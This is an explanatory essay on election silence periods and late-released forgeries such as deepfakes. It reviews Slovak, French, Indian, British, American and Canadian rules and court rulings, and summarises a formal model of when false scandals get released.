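# Election silence periods and fabricated evidence: when false claims cannot be answered in time

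## What a silence period is and how it could help a forger

An election silence period is a span before and during voting when law or regulation bans campaigning, or media coverage that could help or harm a candidate. It is also called a moratorium, blackout or day of reflection. Most member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, have one, usually lasting a day, according to the *Report on Electoral Law and Electoral Administration in Europe* (2020) by the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law. Slovakia's is longer, at 48 hours. For Mexico's first election of federal judges, campaigning had to stop three full days before the vote, according to the notice *Concluyen campañas para dar paso al periodo de reflexión de tres días* (2025). Ten of the 31 jurisdictions reviewed in the *Consultation Document* (2024) by Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's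 media regulator, have no such rule.

A silence period is meant to give voters some calm before they choose. But it can help someone who releases a forgery late, such as the recording that circulated in the last days before Slovakia's 2023 election. The candidates and broadcasters who could expose the forgery may have to keep quiet, while an anonymous account that posts it has little reason to obey the rules.

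The objection that a silence period can stop people from answering a false charge dates back at least to *Mills v. Alabama* (1966). Alabama had banned electioneering on election day, and the state's highest court defended the ban as protection against last-minute charges that nobody had time to answer. The U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that people could still make such charges until midnight before election day, and that the law then made it a crime to reply on election day, "the only time they can be effectively answered". The case concerned a newspaper editorial, and the justices reasoned from the law's logic, without data on voters. Whether the objection holds for a forged recording depends on how many people the rule keeps from hearing the fake and how many it keeps from hearing the correction.

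### The terms

Fabricated evidence is a forged recording, image, document or record offered as proof that something happened. Listeners must decide whether to trust the person making a bare accusation, but a forgery comes with apparent proof, so a denial may not be enough. One kind of forgery is the deepfake, which is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019), a law review article on the harms such forgeries could do, gives the example of a fake audio clip that "reveals" a candidate's crimes on the eve of an election.

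The response window is the time between the release of a claim and the decision it could affect. Strictly, each voter has their own. It has already ended for someone who voted early, and it is longest for someone who votes just before the polls close.

Rebuttal latency is the time from a false claim's release until somebody publishes a correction. The time the correction then takes to reach people is best counted separately. If a fake appears 30 hours before the polls close and the first correction comes out 12 hours later, the correction has at most 18 hours to spread. If the latency is longer than the time between the fake's release and the close of polls, the correction reaches nobody in time.

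Uncorrected exposure is the number of people who have come across a false claim but not a correction by the time they decide how to vote. A forger wants this number to be large. According to Chesney and Citron, an attacker would ideally release a fake early enough for it to circulate but too late for the victim to debunk it.

### Why countries have silence periods

The usual reason for a silence period is to give voters time to think. The Venice Commission describes it as a pause in which voters can "absorb and digest" what they heard during the campaign and choose without pressure, and the Mexican notice gives much the same explanation. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, has collected election standards, including one that parties should stop active campaigning a day or two before the vote so that people can weigh the options freely.

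Another reason is fairness to voters and candidates. Coimisiún na Meán wanted somebody who votes in the evening to have the same information as somebody who voted in the morning. Fairness to candidates means giving them an equal chance to reply. French law has a separate rule for this. According to La Vie communale's *La propagande électorale*, a guide for local officials, a candidate may not raise a new point of controversy so late that opponents cannot usefully answer before the campaign ends.

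The Irish regulator also said that a silence period makes it harder for unverified or hard-to-verify information to circulate widely just before a vote. Defenders of the rule can therefore argue that it protects against the same attack that critics say it helps. Some of the public agrees with them. In a telephone survey of about 1,000 Irish adults in June 2024, 22 per cent of those who wanted to keep some restriction gave as their main reason that last-minute information, accurate or not, can sway decisions. Slightly more, 27 per cent, said that people had already made up their minds by then.

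None of this amounts to an international norm. In 1999 the Council of Europe's ministers asked member states only to "consider the merits" of banning partisan messages on the day before voting, in the text that the Carter Center reproduces. A later recommendation, which the European Audiovisual Observatory summarised, also treats a day of reflection as optional. *Length of the election campaign and the electoral silence period* (Del Monte and Kotanidis, 2023) notes a proposal, then awaiting adoption, for a common 48-hour silence before European Parliament elections.

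### Lateness and the rule against answering

A forger does not need a silence period, only a deadline that falls before the truth comes out. Chesney and Citron use the term "decisional chokepoints" for narrow windows in which people make decisions they cannot take back, and an election is only one example. Another is the draft in which American basketball teams take turns picking new players, where nobody imposes silence. A fake video of a prospect can scare off cautious teams, and by the time the truth comes out, the picks have been made and the player may have lost millions of dollars in salary.

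A fake that went unanswered during a silence period might have gone unanswered anyway, so the lack of a reply does not by itself prove that the rule was to blame. French election judges consider lateness in its own right. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, a French minister explained that a judge reviewing a defamatory attack considers the margin of votes and whether the candidate had a chance to respond, given how serious the attack was and how close to polling day it came.

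A silence rule restricts what people may publish shortly before the polls close, which affects both the fake and the correction, but it doesn't change how much time there is to respond. Coimisiún na Meán's *Response to Consultation and Decision Paper* (2024) calls the effect of the Irish rule "two-fold": it reduced the reach of late material that could mislead voters, and it stopped broadcasters from rebutting that material. Such a rule makes a late falsehood more harmful only if it holds back corrections more than the falsehood itself. The regulator abolished the rule after concluding that letting broadcasters respond now did more good than limiting the reach of misleading material. It based that conclusion on the public's trust in broadcasters and the growth of online media, and had no count of the voters affected in either way.

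There are reasons to expect an imbalance. The Irish ban, which ran from 2pm on the day before the vote until the polls closed, applied to radio and television but not to newspapers, websites or social media. Where a ban does extend to social networks, people often ignore it. The Venice Commission names Cyprus, Malta and Ukraine as examples, and adds that many violations come from websites outside the country's jurisdiction. Online material also stays up. The Venice Commission, in a set of principles that the Carter Center quotes, notes that voters can still watch ordinary campaign videos on the day before the election without any further action by a party. The same is true of a fake that somebody posts an hour before the silence begins, but of a correction only if it exists by then.

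### What a correction has to pass through

Before a correction can help, someone has to notice the fake, establish that it is false, publish that finding and get it to the people who heard the fake. A silence rule mainly restricts the last two steps.

Candidates can be slow to learn of a fake clip that spreads through private groups or small accounts. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reported that Britain's Electoral Commission is building a system to alert candidates to significant deepfakes within three hours of their appearance on social media. That delay would take up little of a two-day silence period but a large part of polling day, and candidates would still need time to answer the deepfake after the alert.

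The victim of a forgery knows what she said, but anyone deciding whether to believe her has a much harder time verifying it. Genuine material can also be hard to verify. Just after the Irish silence period began on the day before the March 2024 referendums, a website published a leaked government document. According to Coimisiún na Meán, voters and other news outlets struggled to determine before the polls opened whether it was authentic or what it meant. The document was real, so a broadcaster that rushed to call it a forgery would have misled people.

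The rule applies most directly to publication, where editors' nervousness may matter more than the rule's wording. The Irish guidelines allowed uncontroversial facts about the poll but told broadcasters to avoid any content, including breaking news, that they believed was likely to influence voters' decisions. A report that a damaging recording is fake could fit either description. The ACE Project, an online reference work on running elections, gives older examples of how caution spreads. Israel's broadcasting authority tended to interpret the ban very strictly to avoid being held responsible for a breach. In Bosnia in 1998, regulators found that most violations came from uncertainty about the rules, yet after one station broadcast interviews with two political leaders, a complaints body struck nine of their party's candidates off the list. An editor who remembered that might well delay a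 refutation until after the vote.

A silence period that binds candidates and broadcasters may still leave others, such as election officials, free to answer false claims. The Election Commission of India (2026), which enforces a 48-hour silence period, said that officials had acted on more than 11,000 social media posts during that spring's state elections by removing them, opening police cases or issuing clarifications and rebuttals. That total covers the weeks since the elections were announced, so it is weak evidence of how fast officials can answer in the last two days. Voters also may not believe an official body about a candidate as readily as they believe it about voting machines.

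The last step is spread, which depends on where people get their information. In the Irish survey, 58 per cent of people aged 55 or over named television or radio as their most important source of election information, compared with 13 per cent of those aged 18 to 34. A broadcast ban protects people who would have heard of the fake only from a broadcaster, but it harms people who see the fake online and would have heard the correction on the radio. Whether the ban does more good than harm depends on how large these two groups are.

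### An invented example

The following numbers are made up to show how the two effects combine. If *N* people hear a fake before they vote, and a share *c* of them also receive a correction in time, uncorrected exposure is *N* × (1 − *c*).

Suppose somebody releases a forged recording on the eve of a vote in a country with no silence rule. Broadcasters discuss it, so 150,000 people hear it, and corrections reach 60 per cent of them, leaving 60,000 who don't hear a correction. Now suppose the country has a silence rule, and broadcasters neither repeat nor refute the recording. Only 100,000 people hear it, but corrections reach just 25 per cent of them, leaving 75,000 who don't hear one.

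| Invented case | People who hear the fake | Share reached by a correction | Uncorrected exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Released a week earlier, no silence rule | 150,000 | 90% | 15,000 |
| Released on the eve, no silence rule | 150,000 | 60% | 60,000 |
| Released on the eve, with a silence rule | 100,000 | 25% | 75,000 |
| The same, with a smaller audience | 70,000 | 25% | 52,500 |

The first row, in which the forger releases the fake a week earlier, lets us separate the effect of late release from the effect of the silence rule. Releasing the fake late adds 45,000 to uncorrected exposure, and the silence rule adds another 15,000. A reader who compared only the first and third rows would mistakenly attribute the whole 60,000 increase to the rule.

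In the third row, the rule cuts the audience by a third but still does harm, because the share of listeners who get no correction rises from 40 to 75 per cent. Changing either the audience size or the reach of corrections can reverse this result. If broadcasters' silence keeps the audience down to 70,000, uncorrected exposure is 52,500 and the victim is better off with the rule. With corrections still reaching 25 per cent of the audience, the rule helps the victim whenever the audience is below 80,000. If the audience stays at 100,000, the rule helps once corrections reach more than 40 per cent of it, which a candidate with a large online following might manage.

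The number of people who hear a forged recording without a correction also does not show how many votes it changed. Some listeners will not believe the recording, others will not care, and a correction does not always undo the damage. Many will have already decided how to vote, though perhaps fewer than one might think. In surveys of people who voted in the Irish referendums of March 2024, 28 per cent on one question and 30 per cent on the other said they had decided on the day before the vote or on the day itself. Coimisiún na Meán concluded from this that nearly 30 per cent had decided under the silence rule, which is slightly too high because the rule began only at 2pm on the day before the vote.

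Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the table. Legal texts and judgments show who may publish a correction, and so how far the 60 per cent could fall when a rule takes effect. A formal model of timing can help assess whether a forger does best to wait, which is the choice between the first two rows. Measurements of how falsehoods and corrections spread can replace the 150,000 and the 60 per cent with real figures. Case reports can do the same for single elections, but nobody can rerun an election without its silence rule to fill in the missing row. Experiments with voters can show how many votes the victim loses for each listener who hears no correction, and how many are still lost for each listener who does. Reforms such as Ireland's change both the audience and the reach of corrections, so they could raise or lower uncorrected exposure.

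## What the laws forbid, whom they bind, and what courts have said about the right to answer

Slovakia's campaign act, Národná rada Slovenskej republiky's *Zákon o volebnej kampani* (2014), contains two bans that could stop someone from answering a late forgery. Section 2 ends the campaign 48 hours before election day and mainly concerns parties and candidates. Section 14 forbids the media to publish information about parties and candidates, favourable or unfavourable, on radio and television, in on-demand video services, in periodicals and other publications, and in news agency reports. That ban also starts 48 hours before election day and lasts until voting ends. It does not apply to broadcasting over the internet.

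### The Slovak rule and its penalties

The act counts the 48 hours back from the start of election day, so for a Saturday election the silence begins at midnight between Wednesday and Thursday. Slovak polling stations normally close at ten in the evening, so the silence lasts about 70 hours. An older version, found in an English translation of the National Council of the Slovak Republic's *Act on Election Campaign*, counted back from the opening of the polls. The Slovak Spectator (2016) therefore reported that the ban would begin at seven on a Thursday morning.

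The midnight version almost certainly applied in September 2023, because the wording of both bans is the same in the text in force in April 2022 and in the text that Slovakia's Supreme Administrative Court quoted in a June 2025 judgment (Najvyšší správny súd Slovenskej republiky, 2025).

Sections 19 and 20 of the campaign act, as they stood in April 2022, set these fines for breaking the silence:

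| Who breaks the silence | Fine |
| --- | --- |
| A political party | €30,000 to €300,000 |
| A presidential candidate | €5,000 to €50,000 |
| A local or regional candidate | €1,000 to €10,000 |
| A publisher or news agency | €1,000 to €10,000 |
| A company or sole trader | €3,000 to €100,000 |
| An individual campaigning in a public place | €300 to €30,000 |

A party is fined even if only one candidate on its list campaigned late, and in a coalition each member party is fined. Broadcasters face penalties under a separate media law. If officials decide that a candidate's answer to a forgery was campaigning, the party is fined at least €30,000, which is the most that a private person can be fined under this act for spreading the forgery. The forger may face more severe punishment under other laws, including for a criminal offence that Slovakia added in 2025, but only if the police find him.

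### Whether a denial breaks the rule

Section 14 has no exception for true statements, news or replies. A neighbouring section excludes news and current affairs programmes from the definition of political advertising, but section 14 applies to information of any kind. A report that a recording is fake helps the candidate whose voice the recording imitates. So, read literally, the section forbids both playing the recording and reporting that it is fake.

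The candidate has a better argument than the newsroom for being allowed to deny the recording. Section 2 defines a campaign as activity, usually paid for, that promotes a party's or candidate's work, aims and programme in order to win office, and it includes activity against them. Someone who says only "that is not my voice" is not promoting a programme. The act may therefore let the candidate deny the recording but forbid the evening news to report the denial.

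Slovakia's media regulator, the Council for Media Services, has applied the silence more leniently than the law's wording requires. Andrej Krajňák of the civic group VIA IURIS reviewed its decisions on the 2024 presidential election for Orosz and Makaturová's conference collection *Právna regulácia volebnej kampane a jej uplatňovanie vo volebnej praxi* (2025). In one programme shown during the silence, the former Czech president Miloš Zeman greeted the candidate Peter Pellegrini and wished him success, which the council considered clear support for a candidate. It took a different view of a broadcast press conference at which opposition politicians criticised a candidate. The council accepted that the criticism could count as information against him, but said the politicians were reacting to something the governing coalition had just done, and that the silence was not meant to stop them from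 commenting on a candidate's actions in public office.

A newsroom could use the same reasoning to defend a prompt report that a recording is fake. The defence would be weaker if the recording was about the election itself, because the council relied on the criticism not being about the campaign. The decisions date from 2024, so editors could not have cited them in September 2023.

Many voters would look for such a report online, where the rule is unclear. Národná rada Slovenskej republiky's *Zákon o publikáciách* (2022), a law on publishers in force since August 2022, counts a news website as a periodical publication. Section 14 of the campaign act does not settle whether this newer definition applies there. If it does, section 14 covers an article on a news site, but the exemption for internet broadcasting might still protect a live video stream. A newsroom could then refute a forgery on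 live video but not in writing.

The law on social media was no clearer. The Slovak Spectator's *Municipal elections* (2018) stated that the silence covered online campaigns, including those on social networks. In January 2019, the Constitutional Court held that Facebook was not a mass medium under section 14, partly because users had to register. A lawyer in 2023 could have found support for advising a candidate either to post a denial or to keep quiet.

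Under the wording that Národná rada Slovenskej republiky (2025) adopted, Slovak law also requires an outlet that publishes a false or incomplete factual claim affecting someone's honour, dignity or privacy to publish a correction on request, free of charge. The 2022 law already contained rights of reply and correction, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. These rights apply only to publishers, news websites and agencies, so they are of little use against an anonymous account. The 2022 law also requires outlets to carry urgent notices from public authorities, but the examples in its footnotes concern war and states of emergency.

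Outsiders who want to help have even less freedom. Since 2019 the campaign act has reserved campaigning for parties and candidates and forbidden anyone else to support or oppose them during the campaign. A civic group that buys advertisements to expose a forgery risks a fine of up to €100,000, both before and during the silence, if officials regard the advertisements as support for the victim. Ladislav Orosz, a constitutional lawyer and co-editor of the Orosz and Makaturová volume, considers this restriction incompatible with the constitution's protection of free speech.

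### Silence rules in other countries

Silence periods described as "48 hours" can differ in length by almost a day. India's ends when the polls close, so it lasts 48 hours. Argentina's begins 48 hours before the polls open and continues through voting, so it lasts about 58. All durations in the table include voting hours.

| Country | Length | What the rule restricts | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
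| Slovakia | About 70 hours | Campaigning, and media information for or against candidates | Parties, candidates, media and others |
| Australia | About 66 hours | Election advertisements on radio and television | Broadcasters |
| Argentina | About 58 hours | Public acts of campaigning, and opinion polls | Everyone |
| India | 48 hours | Election meetings, and election matter on television and in cinemas | Everyone |
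| France | Up to 44 hours | Leaflets, meetings, mass phone calls and electronic propaganda | Everyone |
| United Kingdom | 15 hours | Broadcast discussion and analysis of election issues | Broadcasters |
| United States | None | Only campaigning close to polling stations, under state laws | Everyone |

For the victim of a forgery, what a silence period restricts matters more than how long it lasts. Australia's blackout is one of the longest in the table, but it covers only advertising. A candidate there can't buy air time after the Wednesday before a Saturday vote, but she can still deny a forged recording in a television interview, in a newspaper or online, and reporters can investigate it.

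India's rule is shorter and harsher. Section 126 of the Representation of the People Act 1951 makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to show "election matter" on television or similar equipment during the silence period. Election matter is anything intended or calculated to influence the result. A candidate's televised denial might well qualify, but a newspaper could print the same denial because the section does not mention the press. India also votes in phases, so a speech broadcast from a state where the campaign is still running can reach voters elsewhere whose silence period has begun.

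From the start of the day before the vote, article L49 of France's electoral code bans electronic messages that amount to election propaganda. A bare statement that a recording is forged is arguably not propaganda, but that defence is much weaker if the candidate also asks for votes or blames a rival for the forgery. Argentina's electoral code bans "public acts" of campaigning, so a candidate's lawyer would have to decide whether a press conference about a forgery is one.

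Canada bans election advertising on polling day, but an advertisement already on the internet may stay up as long as nobody changes it. This gives an advantage to whoever publishes first, because a new advertisement answering it has to wait until the polls close. The ban covers paid messages, so a candidate can still answer in an ordinary post, but she cannot pay to show that post to the people who saw the attack.

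### Officials who could correct a falsehood

Civil servants are often best placed to expose a forged government document, and some countries restrict them for much longer than they restrict candidates. Britain has no general ban on campaigning before a vote, but its officials become much quieter as an election approaches. For nearly six weeks before the general election of July 2024, guidance from the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, required civil servants to avoid anything that might cast doubt on their impartiality or compete with candidates for the public's attention.

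The guidance let departments keep providing facts about existing policy, so it did not forbid them to disown a forgery. But a denial may help one side. If a forged memo showed a minister planning to close hospitals, a department that called it fake would help the minister's party, so a cautious official might want a senior colleague's approval first. Getting approval could take up much of the short time available to respond, even though no law required the delay.

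British referendums have a stricter rule. In the 28 days before the vote, section 125 of the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 bars ministers, government departments, councils and most publicly funded bodies from publishing material about the issues. The Act exempts press notices and answers to specific requests, so a department can tell a journalist who asks that a document is forged, or announce it in a press notice, but it cannot send a leaflet to every household.

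The US Justice Department has a custom, though not a rule, of avoiding public steps in an investigation shortly before an election if they could affect the vote. Officials often speak of a 60-day period. Investigators who had traced a forged recording to its maker might therefore hesitate to announce their finding, even though everyone else would remain free to talk about the recording.

### *Mills v. Alabama* and the crime of answering

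The classic objection to silence laws comes from an Alabama case. On election day in November 1962, the *Birmingham Post-Herald* published an editorial urging voters to replace the city's commissioners with a mayor and council. The state prosecuted the editor, James E. Mills, under its ban on election-day electioneering.

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Supreme Court rested mainly on the freedom of the press to discuss public affairs. Alabama had defended the ban by pointing to late charges, and Black answered that the law allowed such charges but punished replies to them. The ruling is narrower than its reputation, because the justices expressly left aside a state's power to regulate conduct around polling stations. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Court upheld a ban on campaigning within 100 feet of the entrance to a polling place.

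Black's reasoning applies whatever hour the silence starts. If a legislature moves the start from Saturday to Thursday, attackers can act until Wednesday night. Someone attacked in the last minute still cannot reply before the silence begins, and must now wait longer for it to end. A legislature can weaken the objection only by restricting what may be said before the silence starts, or by allowing replies during it.

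American law protects a candidate's freedom to answer a forgery released on the eve of an election, but it does not make anyone carry her answer. Florida once required any newspaper that attacked a candidate's record to print the candidate's reply free of charge. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that law because it took decisions about content away from editors.

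### France's ban on attacks that come too late

Article L48-2 of the French electoral code is the rule, mentioned earlier, against raising a new point of controversy when opponents can no longer answer usefully before the campaign ends. The campaign for a Sunday vote ends at midnight on Friday, so a candidate who publishes a damaging document late on Friday evening may break the rule even though nearly two days of the response window remain. French law thus counts only the time in which the opponent is allowed to reply. At least on paper, the rule is a good answer to Black's objection because it restricts the accusation before the silence begins.

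But the article binds only candidates, not anonymous accounts or foreign governments. A forger who works for a candidate also has good reason to hide the connection. Enforcement depends mostly on judges who hear complaints after the vote.

A dispute in the Territoire de Belfort shows how slow that remedy can be. Before the second round of the June 2017 parliamentary election, leaflets circulated that could lead supporters of two eliminated parties to believe their parties wanted them to vote against Christophe Grudler. His opponent, Ian Boucard, won. In December the Conseil constitutionnel, which judges disputes over parliamentary elections, annulled the result because the leaflets could have misled voters. The court was concerned with the leaflets' deception rather than their timing, but they were close to fabricated evidence because they falsely suggested where the parties stood. Voters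 elected Boucard again in February 2018, nearly eight months after the original vote.

An annulment, unlike a fine, lets voters decide again with the facts in front of them. But it requires proof that somebody broke the rules and a result close enough for the breach to have mattered. A convincing forgery may sway enough voters to produce a comfortable margin, which weakens the harmed candidate's case for annulment.

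### What courts have made of late opinion polls

Courts have considered the shortage of time more closely in cases about opinion polls. A faulty poll published in the last days of a campaign resembles a late forgery in that voters may rely on it before experts have time to examine it.

In *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998) the government used this argument to defend a ban on publishing polls in the last three days of a federal campaign. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban by five to three. Justice Michel Bastarache, writing for the majority, accepted that protecting voters from inaccurate late polls was a legitimate aim. But he presumed that voters were reasonable and knew from experience that polls could be wrong, and he found little evidence that faulty polls had misled many of them. The ban also suppressed accurate polls. Parliament could instead have required pollsters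 to publish their methods, which would have helped readers judge the polls. Justice Charles Gonthier, in dissent, considered three days a modest restriction that allowed time to check and criticise the figures.

The majority's reasoning is less convincing when applied to forged recordings. Voters see dozens of polls and can compare them with one another and with past results. They may encounter only one forged recording in a campaign, with nothing to compare it to, and the forger will not publish his method. But the majority's objection to suppressing accurate material is stronger here. A poll ban keeps accurate polls from voters, and a general silence also keeps the correction of a forgery from them.

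In 2019, Slovakia's parliament extended the pre-election ban on publishing polls from 14 days to 50, and President Zuzana Čaputová challenged the change. The Constitutional Court suspended the extension within two weeks of receiving her petition and later struck it down. In *Nález Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky PL. ÚS 26/2019-134* (2021), the court found that the longer ban violated, among other provisions, the guarantees of free expression and information in the Slovak constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights. It dismissed the rest of the petition, which included claims about equality and free political competition.

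The stated purpose of the 50-day ban on publishing polls was to protect voters from disinformation. Čaputová argued that a legislature may not restrict people's right to information to protect them from information. She also pointed out that parties could keep commissioning and reading polls while the public could not. Silence about a forged recording creates a similar gap, because the candidate and the reporters who have checked it know that it is fake, but the voters who heard it do not. By April 2022 the campaign act banned the publication of polls for 48 hours before election day and during voting, in line with Slovakia's other election silence rules.

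### Text messages in a Slovak village

The Slovak ruling most relevant to replies came from Štefanovce, a village with 73 registered voters. Its mayoral election in March 2025 ended 25 votes to 24. Two days before the vote, after the silence period had begun, the eventual winner sent at least seven villagers a message by text or Facebook Messenger. He joked that he would not promise them an airport or a railway line, said he wanted to do his best for the village, and asked for their support. He also invited supporters and opponents to light refreshments. The losing candidate asked the Supreme Administrative Court to annul the election.

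Slovakia's Supreme Administrative Court held that the messages broke the silence. The winner had argued that private messages were not publication in any of the media that section 14 lists. Older Constitutional Court decisions supported him, since they had treated section 14 as the limit of the ban in local elections. But the judges decided that section 2 was a separate prohibition. They reasoned that much campaigning had moved online, and that a silence covering only traditional media would leave free competition between candidates unprotected. They considered a message's purpose and content, whether voters received it, and whether it came from the candidate or party. They gave no weight to its form or to the fact that the messages were free.

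The judges still voted five to none to let the result stand. Slovak courts annul an election only if a breach of the law is causally linked to the disputed result and serious enough to cast doubt on whether that result reflected the voters' will. To assess seriousness, the judges looked mainly at the content of the messages, especially whether they contained new and sudden information that the rival could no longer answer before the vote. The messages contained none. The one-vote margin made no difference, because the judges did not believe that such general promises could have swayed even one villager.

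A candidate who circulated a forged recording of a rival during the silence would probably fail this test, because the recording is a clear example of sudden information that the rival cannot answer. But the ruling also makes it harder for the rival to defend a reply. Before June 2025 she could argue that the law left her free to message voters directly. Now she must also argue that a plain denial is not campaigning at all. The judges had no reason to consider that point, and a later court could apply their broad approach either way, since a denial promotes no programme but a candidate sends it to voters because she wants to win.

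### The case for keeping a silence

Slovak courts have treated the right to answer as the reason to have a silence law, whereas Black treated it as a reason to strike one down. In 2011 the Constitutional Court said the silence was meant to prevent the spread of sudden information about candidates when nobody can properly respond to it in the campaign. The Supreme Administrative Court relied on that passage in the Štefanovce case.

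Silence periods can limit the spread of a forgery, which is a better defence of them than the usual appeal to calm reflection. A forged clip from an unknown account gains much of its influence when people whom voters recognise repeat it. A rival can demand an explanation, a party can pay to promote the clip and a television presenter can ask whether it is genuine. Because they can all be identified, the law can deter them in a way that it cannot deter the forger. If they keep quiet, many voters may never hear the clip, and others may have little reason to trust it.

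Orosz defends the Slovak rule along similar lines in the Orosz and Makaturová volume. He admits that critics are persuasive when they object that the silence limits speech just when voters are making up their minds, and that no single state can control what circulates on global platforms. But he thinks abolishing it would mean giving up on fair competition at the decisive stage, when information that later proves false or manipulated can change how people vote. He would replace the general ban on campaigning with a short list of prohibited activities that the authorities can check for.

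The defence is much weaker once most voters have heard the recording on their phones, and legislators cannot predict how far a forgery will have spread when the silence begins.

An exception for replies is hard to draft because a reply can also make a new accusation. A candidate who says "That recording is fake" might add "My opponent had it made," which may be false and which the opponent also has no time to refute. Someone would have to separate denials from new accusations within hours, sometimes before anyone knew whether the recording was genuine. Even an exception limited to bare denials would let a guilty candidate disown an authentic recording.

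In the same collection, Michal Piško, director of the anti-corruption group Transparency International Slovakia, calls the present silence period ineffective and unenforceable and proposes limiting it, ideally to the hours of voting. If a longer period remains, he wants an authority that can act immediately against serious breaches, and a way to publish "defensive" information when serious disinformation threatens the fairness of the election. His proposal would keep some of the protection that Orosz values, provided that the authority was fast and voters trusted it.

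### Rules on paper and behaviour in practice

Statutes alone cannot show how people will behave during a silence period, because people act on what they believe the law to be and on how likely they think a penalty is. An editor who risks a fine under the statute for reporting a denial may run the report anyway, and a candidate may stay quiet because a newspaper told her, perhaps wrongly, that the silence covered her Facebook page.

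Slovakia has been slow to impose penalties. The media regulator received 13 complaints about broadcasting in the 2024 presidential election, not all of them about the silence, and opened proceedings on five. It had imposed no penalty by the time VIA IURIS finished its analysis for the Orosz and Makaturová volume. In April 2025, a year after the vote, the interior ministry fined Pellegrini, who won the election, €10,000 because his party had transferred €250,000 to his campaign account during the silence. The campaign act allows the authorities up to five years to impose a fine.

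Given that record, a well-funded party may publish its denial at once and treat a possible fine as a campaign expense, but a small radio station with one lawyer on call may drop the story. The same law can therefore silence the outlets that voters would have believed while barely affecting the politicians. A forger choosing when to release a recording has to guess which of them will respond.

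## A formal model of when to release a damaging claim

A forger who waits until the last moment leaves nobody time to check the forgery, but voters may wonder why the claim came so late. Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin modelled this choice in *When to Drop a Bombshell* (2017; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2018). They concluded that people with false claims wait longer than people with true ones, and that voters' suspicion of late claims limits what anyone gains by waiting. Their model has an election deadline but no silence period, so it mainly concerns the shortage of time before a vote.

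### Who knows what

The model has an opposition group, which wants a candidate to lose, and a typical voter, who decides on election day. At some random moment the group may come across damaging material about the candidate. The voter cannot see whether or when this happens. The group can also judge better than the voter how well the material will hold up. Gratton and colleagues call a scandal real if further checking is likely to show that the candidate is unfit for office, and fake if checking is likely to clear the candidate.

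The group can publish the material at once, publish it later or never publish it. When it publishes, voters react immediately to the timing, because they have some idea of how often real and fake scandals come out at that stage of a campaign. Journalists, rivals and investigators then start checking the claim, and voters learn a little more each day. An earlier release allows more checking before the vote.

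The group cares only about what voters believe on election day. It wants the release to look credible whether its scandal is real or fake. On average, scrutiny helps a group with a real scandal and hurts a group with a fake one.

### Why fakes come out later

If real and fake scandals came out at the same times, voters would learn nothing from the date of a release. That pattern could not last, because a group with a fake would then wait to reduce scrutiny without losing credibility. Nor could every group with a fake keep waiting until the last day, because voters would then believe anything that came out earlier, and a group with a fake could pass for honest by releasing it sooner.

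In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. In one equilibrium of this model, groups with real scandals publish as soon as they have them, while groups with fakes mostly wait, and some never publish. The ratio of fakes to real scandals rises steadily as the election approaches, so voters trust a claim less the later it appears. They don't dismiss late claims entirely, because some real scandals surface late. Fakes also come out later than real scandals in the model's other equilibria, where nobody publishes at certain times because voters would assume the claim was fake.

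Voters can use a scandal's timing to judge whether it is real. In an invented example, 100 scandals are real and 100 are fake, and 20 of the real ones and 80 of the fakes come out late in the campaign. A late scandal then has a 20 per cent chance of being real, and an early one has an 80 per cent chance. A voter who ignored the timing would put both at 50 per cent.

### Why waiting doesn't pay without limit

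To make more exact predictions, Gratton and colleagues assume that people expose fakes at a constant rate, *λ*, and never mistake a real scandal for a fake. Suppose voters think a scandal has probability *m* of being real when it comes out. If nobody has exposed it after a time *d*, that probability rises to *m* / (*m* + (1 − *m*)*e*^(−*λd*)), because a fake might have been exposed by then. If somebody exposes it, the probability falls to zero.

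The table applies their formulas to the values used for one of their graphs. Voters initially think the candidate is equally likely to be fit or unfit, and exposing a fake takes half the campaign on average.

| Share of campaign left at release | Voters' belief on release | Chance that someone exposes a fake before the vote | Belief on election day if nobody has | Average election-day belief for a fake |
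| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One half | 81% | 63% | 92% | 34% |
| One quarter | 43% | 39% | 56% | 34% |
| One tenth | 37% | 18% | 41% | 34% |
| None | 34% | 0% | 34% | 34% |

A fake released halfway through the campaign does great damage if nobody exposes it, but somebody probably will. One released at the last moment is safe from exposure, but voters barely believe it. The lower risk of exposure exactly offsets the loss of credibility, so the last column never changes.

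A group that never releases its fake also ends up at 34 per cent. Voters who have heard no scandal think somewhat better of the candidate than they did at the start, since a real scandal might well have come out by then. So the group gains nothing on average by releasing a fake. Some groups release one anyway, because if none did, voters would believe every scandal and a group could gain a lot from a fake. With these values, nobody releases a fake in the first 46 per cent of the campaign, and one eventually appears in 28 of every 100 campaigns in which the candidate is fit for office.

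Easy forgery makes little difference in this model. The same equilibrium holds even if groups with fakes have them ready from the first day, because voters' suspicion already limits how many they release. This conclusion assumes that voters judge correctly how common fakes are and that a group values every extra point of voters' belief about equally. A group whose candidate is far behind may need a large swing, and might release a fake early despite a high risk of exposure.

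One well-known set of dubious documents was released early. In a draft of their article, Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin (2016) discuss a CBS programme of 8 September 2004, nearly two months before the US presidential election, which used four documents to support claims that George W. Bush had disobeyed orders in the Air National Guard. On 20 September, after people had questioned the documents' authenticity, CBS reported that its source had lied. Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin suggest that voters would have been suspicious of a release just before the election. That is a plausible reason for releasing the documents early, though the draft contains no evidence of what the source was thinking.

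### Fifteen presidential scandals

To test the prediction about timing, Gratton and colleagues used a dataset by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan (2015), which records when the *Washington Post* first mentioned each scandal involving a US president between 1977 and 2008. They kept the first terms of the five presidents who ran for re-election, which left 15 scandals. They then used later press coverage, court decisions and books to classify each scandal as real or fake. A scandal was real if evidence confirmed damaging conduct by the president or people close to him, and fake if a libel case succeeded or all the politicians involved cleared their names.

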